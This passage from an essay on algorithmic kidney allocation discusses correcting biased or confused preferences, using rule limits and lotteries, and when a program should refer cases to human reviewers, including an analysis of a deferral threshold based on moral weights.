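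Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg offer a partial answer because they correct a judgment only by standards that its holder accepts. New information counts if it is relevant and participants see it as relevant. This works well for facts, such as how dangerous skin cancer in remission is. It works less well for confusion, which they admit is hard to distinguish from sensitivity to context. In their example, having many children may count for less if the patient has been convicted of child abuse. Giving the children less weight when the description mentions the conviction looks like good judgment, but a researcher needs a moral view to classify it as good judgment rather than confusion.

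Bias poses a similar problem when people disagree about what counts as bias. In preliminary surveys, the vast majority agreed that race, gender and religion should not affect who gets a kidney, but opinions divided over criminal records and dependents. There is therefore no shared standard for deciding which way the program should correct for those two factors.

### Constraints and lotteries

A designer can also make a consideration a limit on the whole rule instead of weighing it against others. The kidney program that used survey scores only to break ties treated the number of transplants this way. An exchange might also require that patients with type O blood get a match at least 80% as often as other patients.

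A limit still requires data, because an exchange can't cap how often parents of small children lose out unless it records who has small children. The limit also implies a trade-off, even if nobody states it. If the 80% rule results in two fewer transplants a year and moves ten others to type O patients, the designers have accepted one lost transplant for every five redistributed, and that ratio will change as different patients join the pool.

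A lottery needs no data about the patients once someone has decided who may enter. In the constructed example with young and old patients, always picking the young patient went against respondents' values in 6% to 56% of pairs, depending on who had dependents. A coin flip goes against them in 50% of pairs regardless of who has dependents. It therefore avoids the 56% worst case, but it goes against respondents' values much more often than picking the young patient does when the record is informative.

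In 1990 the philosopher John Broome gave a different argument for lotteries, based on fairness. He argued that fairness requires satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength, and that when people with equal claims want something indivisible, giving each an equal chance comes closest to treating them equally. A lottery also rules out a choice made from hidden favouritism. A critic can object that the loser still dies and gains nothing from having had a chance, though some patient will lose under any rule.

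The case for a lottery is weaker when patients' claims are unequal. If one patient would gain 12 years and another 2, a coin flip gives an average of 7 years instead of 12. A weighted lottery would lose fewer years, but someone would have to set the odds, which brings back the problem of unknown weights. McElfresh and colleagues report that many philosophers accept coin flips between equal options, but respondents in their own study also flipped coins between unequal ones. The researchers suggest that people may find this fairer than an arbitrary choice, or may want to avoid a hard decision and the responsibility for it. If avoidance is the main motive, the coin flips are weak evidence that people want hospitals to hold lotteries.

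### Referring cases to a person

A program that can't decide may instead pass the case to someone who can. Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, built such a rule for kidneys from deceased donors, nearly 30% of which went unused in the United States in 2023. The rule decides when a kidney is so likely to go to waste that the organisation offering it should skip patients on the list. Let *p* be the probability that one of the first 100 offers succeeds. Keeping to the list has an expected cost of $1-p$, because the kidney may go unused. Skipping has an expected cost of $\beta p$, because it may bypass patients needlessly. Keeping to the list is better when

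$$p > \frac{1}{1+\beta}$$

Pollack and colleagues set β at 0.5, so that a wasted kidney counts twice as much as a needless bypass and the threshold is two thirds.

Two fairly simple models estimate *p*, each with a 99% interval. A model recommends an action only if its whole interval lies on one side of the threshold, and the program refers the kidney to a reviewer if neither model recommends anything or they disagree. For example, a kidney would stay on the list if both intervals ran from 0.70 to 0.78, but would go to a reviewer if both ran from 0.60 to 0.70. In a test on 21,574 kidneys, the program decided 93.5% of cases and referred 6.5%. Of the better-quality kidneys that had gone unused, it selected 70.1% for faster placement.

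The moral weight β does not come from data, and the intervals reflect uncertainty only in *p*. If β could reasonably be anything from 0.25 to 1, the threshold could be anywhere from 0.8 down to 0.5, and a kidney with an interval of 0.70 to 0.78 ought to go to a reviewer as well. The program could easily apply the same test to β, though it would then refer more cases. Pollack and colleagues also had an AI agent compare the program's rules with published medical research. This comparison can reveal outdated medicine but can't show that β is wrong.

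A missing variable is a more serious problem because it may not make the program uncertain. In the constructed example, unlimited data on age alone would shrink the interval around the weight on youth to zero. The program would never refer a case because of dependents, since it has no evidence that they matter. Asking a language model whether it is unsure may not help either, because the models that Dickerson and colleagues tested rarely flipped a coin.

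Reviewers can supply a missing consideration only if they know the relevant fact, have time to consider it and give it reasonable weight. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg doubt that hospital ethics committees usually have the time. There seems to be no direct evidence from organ allocation on whether reviewers supply what a program lacks. Pollack and colleagues sent their referred kidneys to a more complex program instead of to people. They cite interviews in which 23 health professionals stressed the need for manual oversight of AI decisions, but support for oversight is not evidence of how well reviewers perform. A direct test would give reviewers some files containing a relevant fact that the program ignores, such as a small child at home, and other files containing no such fact. If reviewers changed the program's decision about equally often in both groups, they would be adding their own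 inconsistency rather than the missing consideration.
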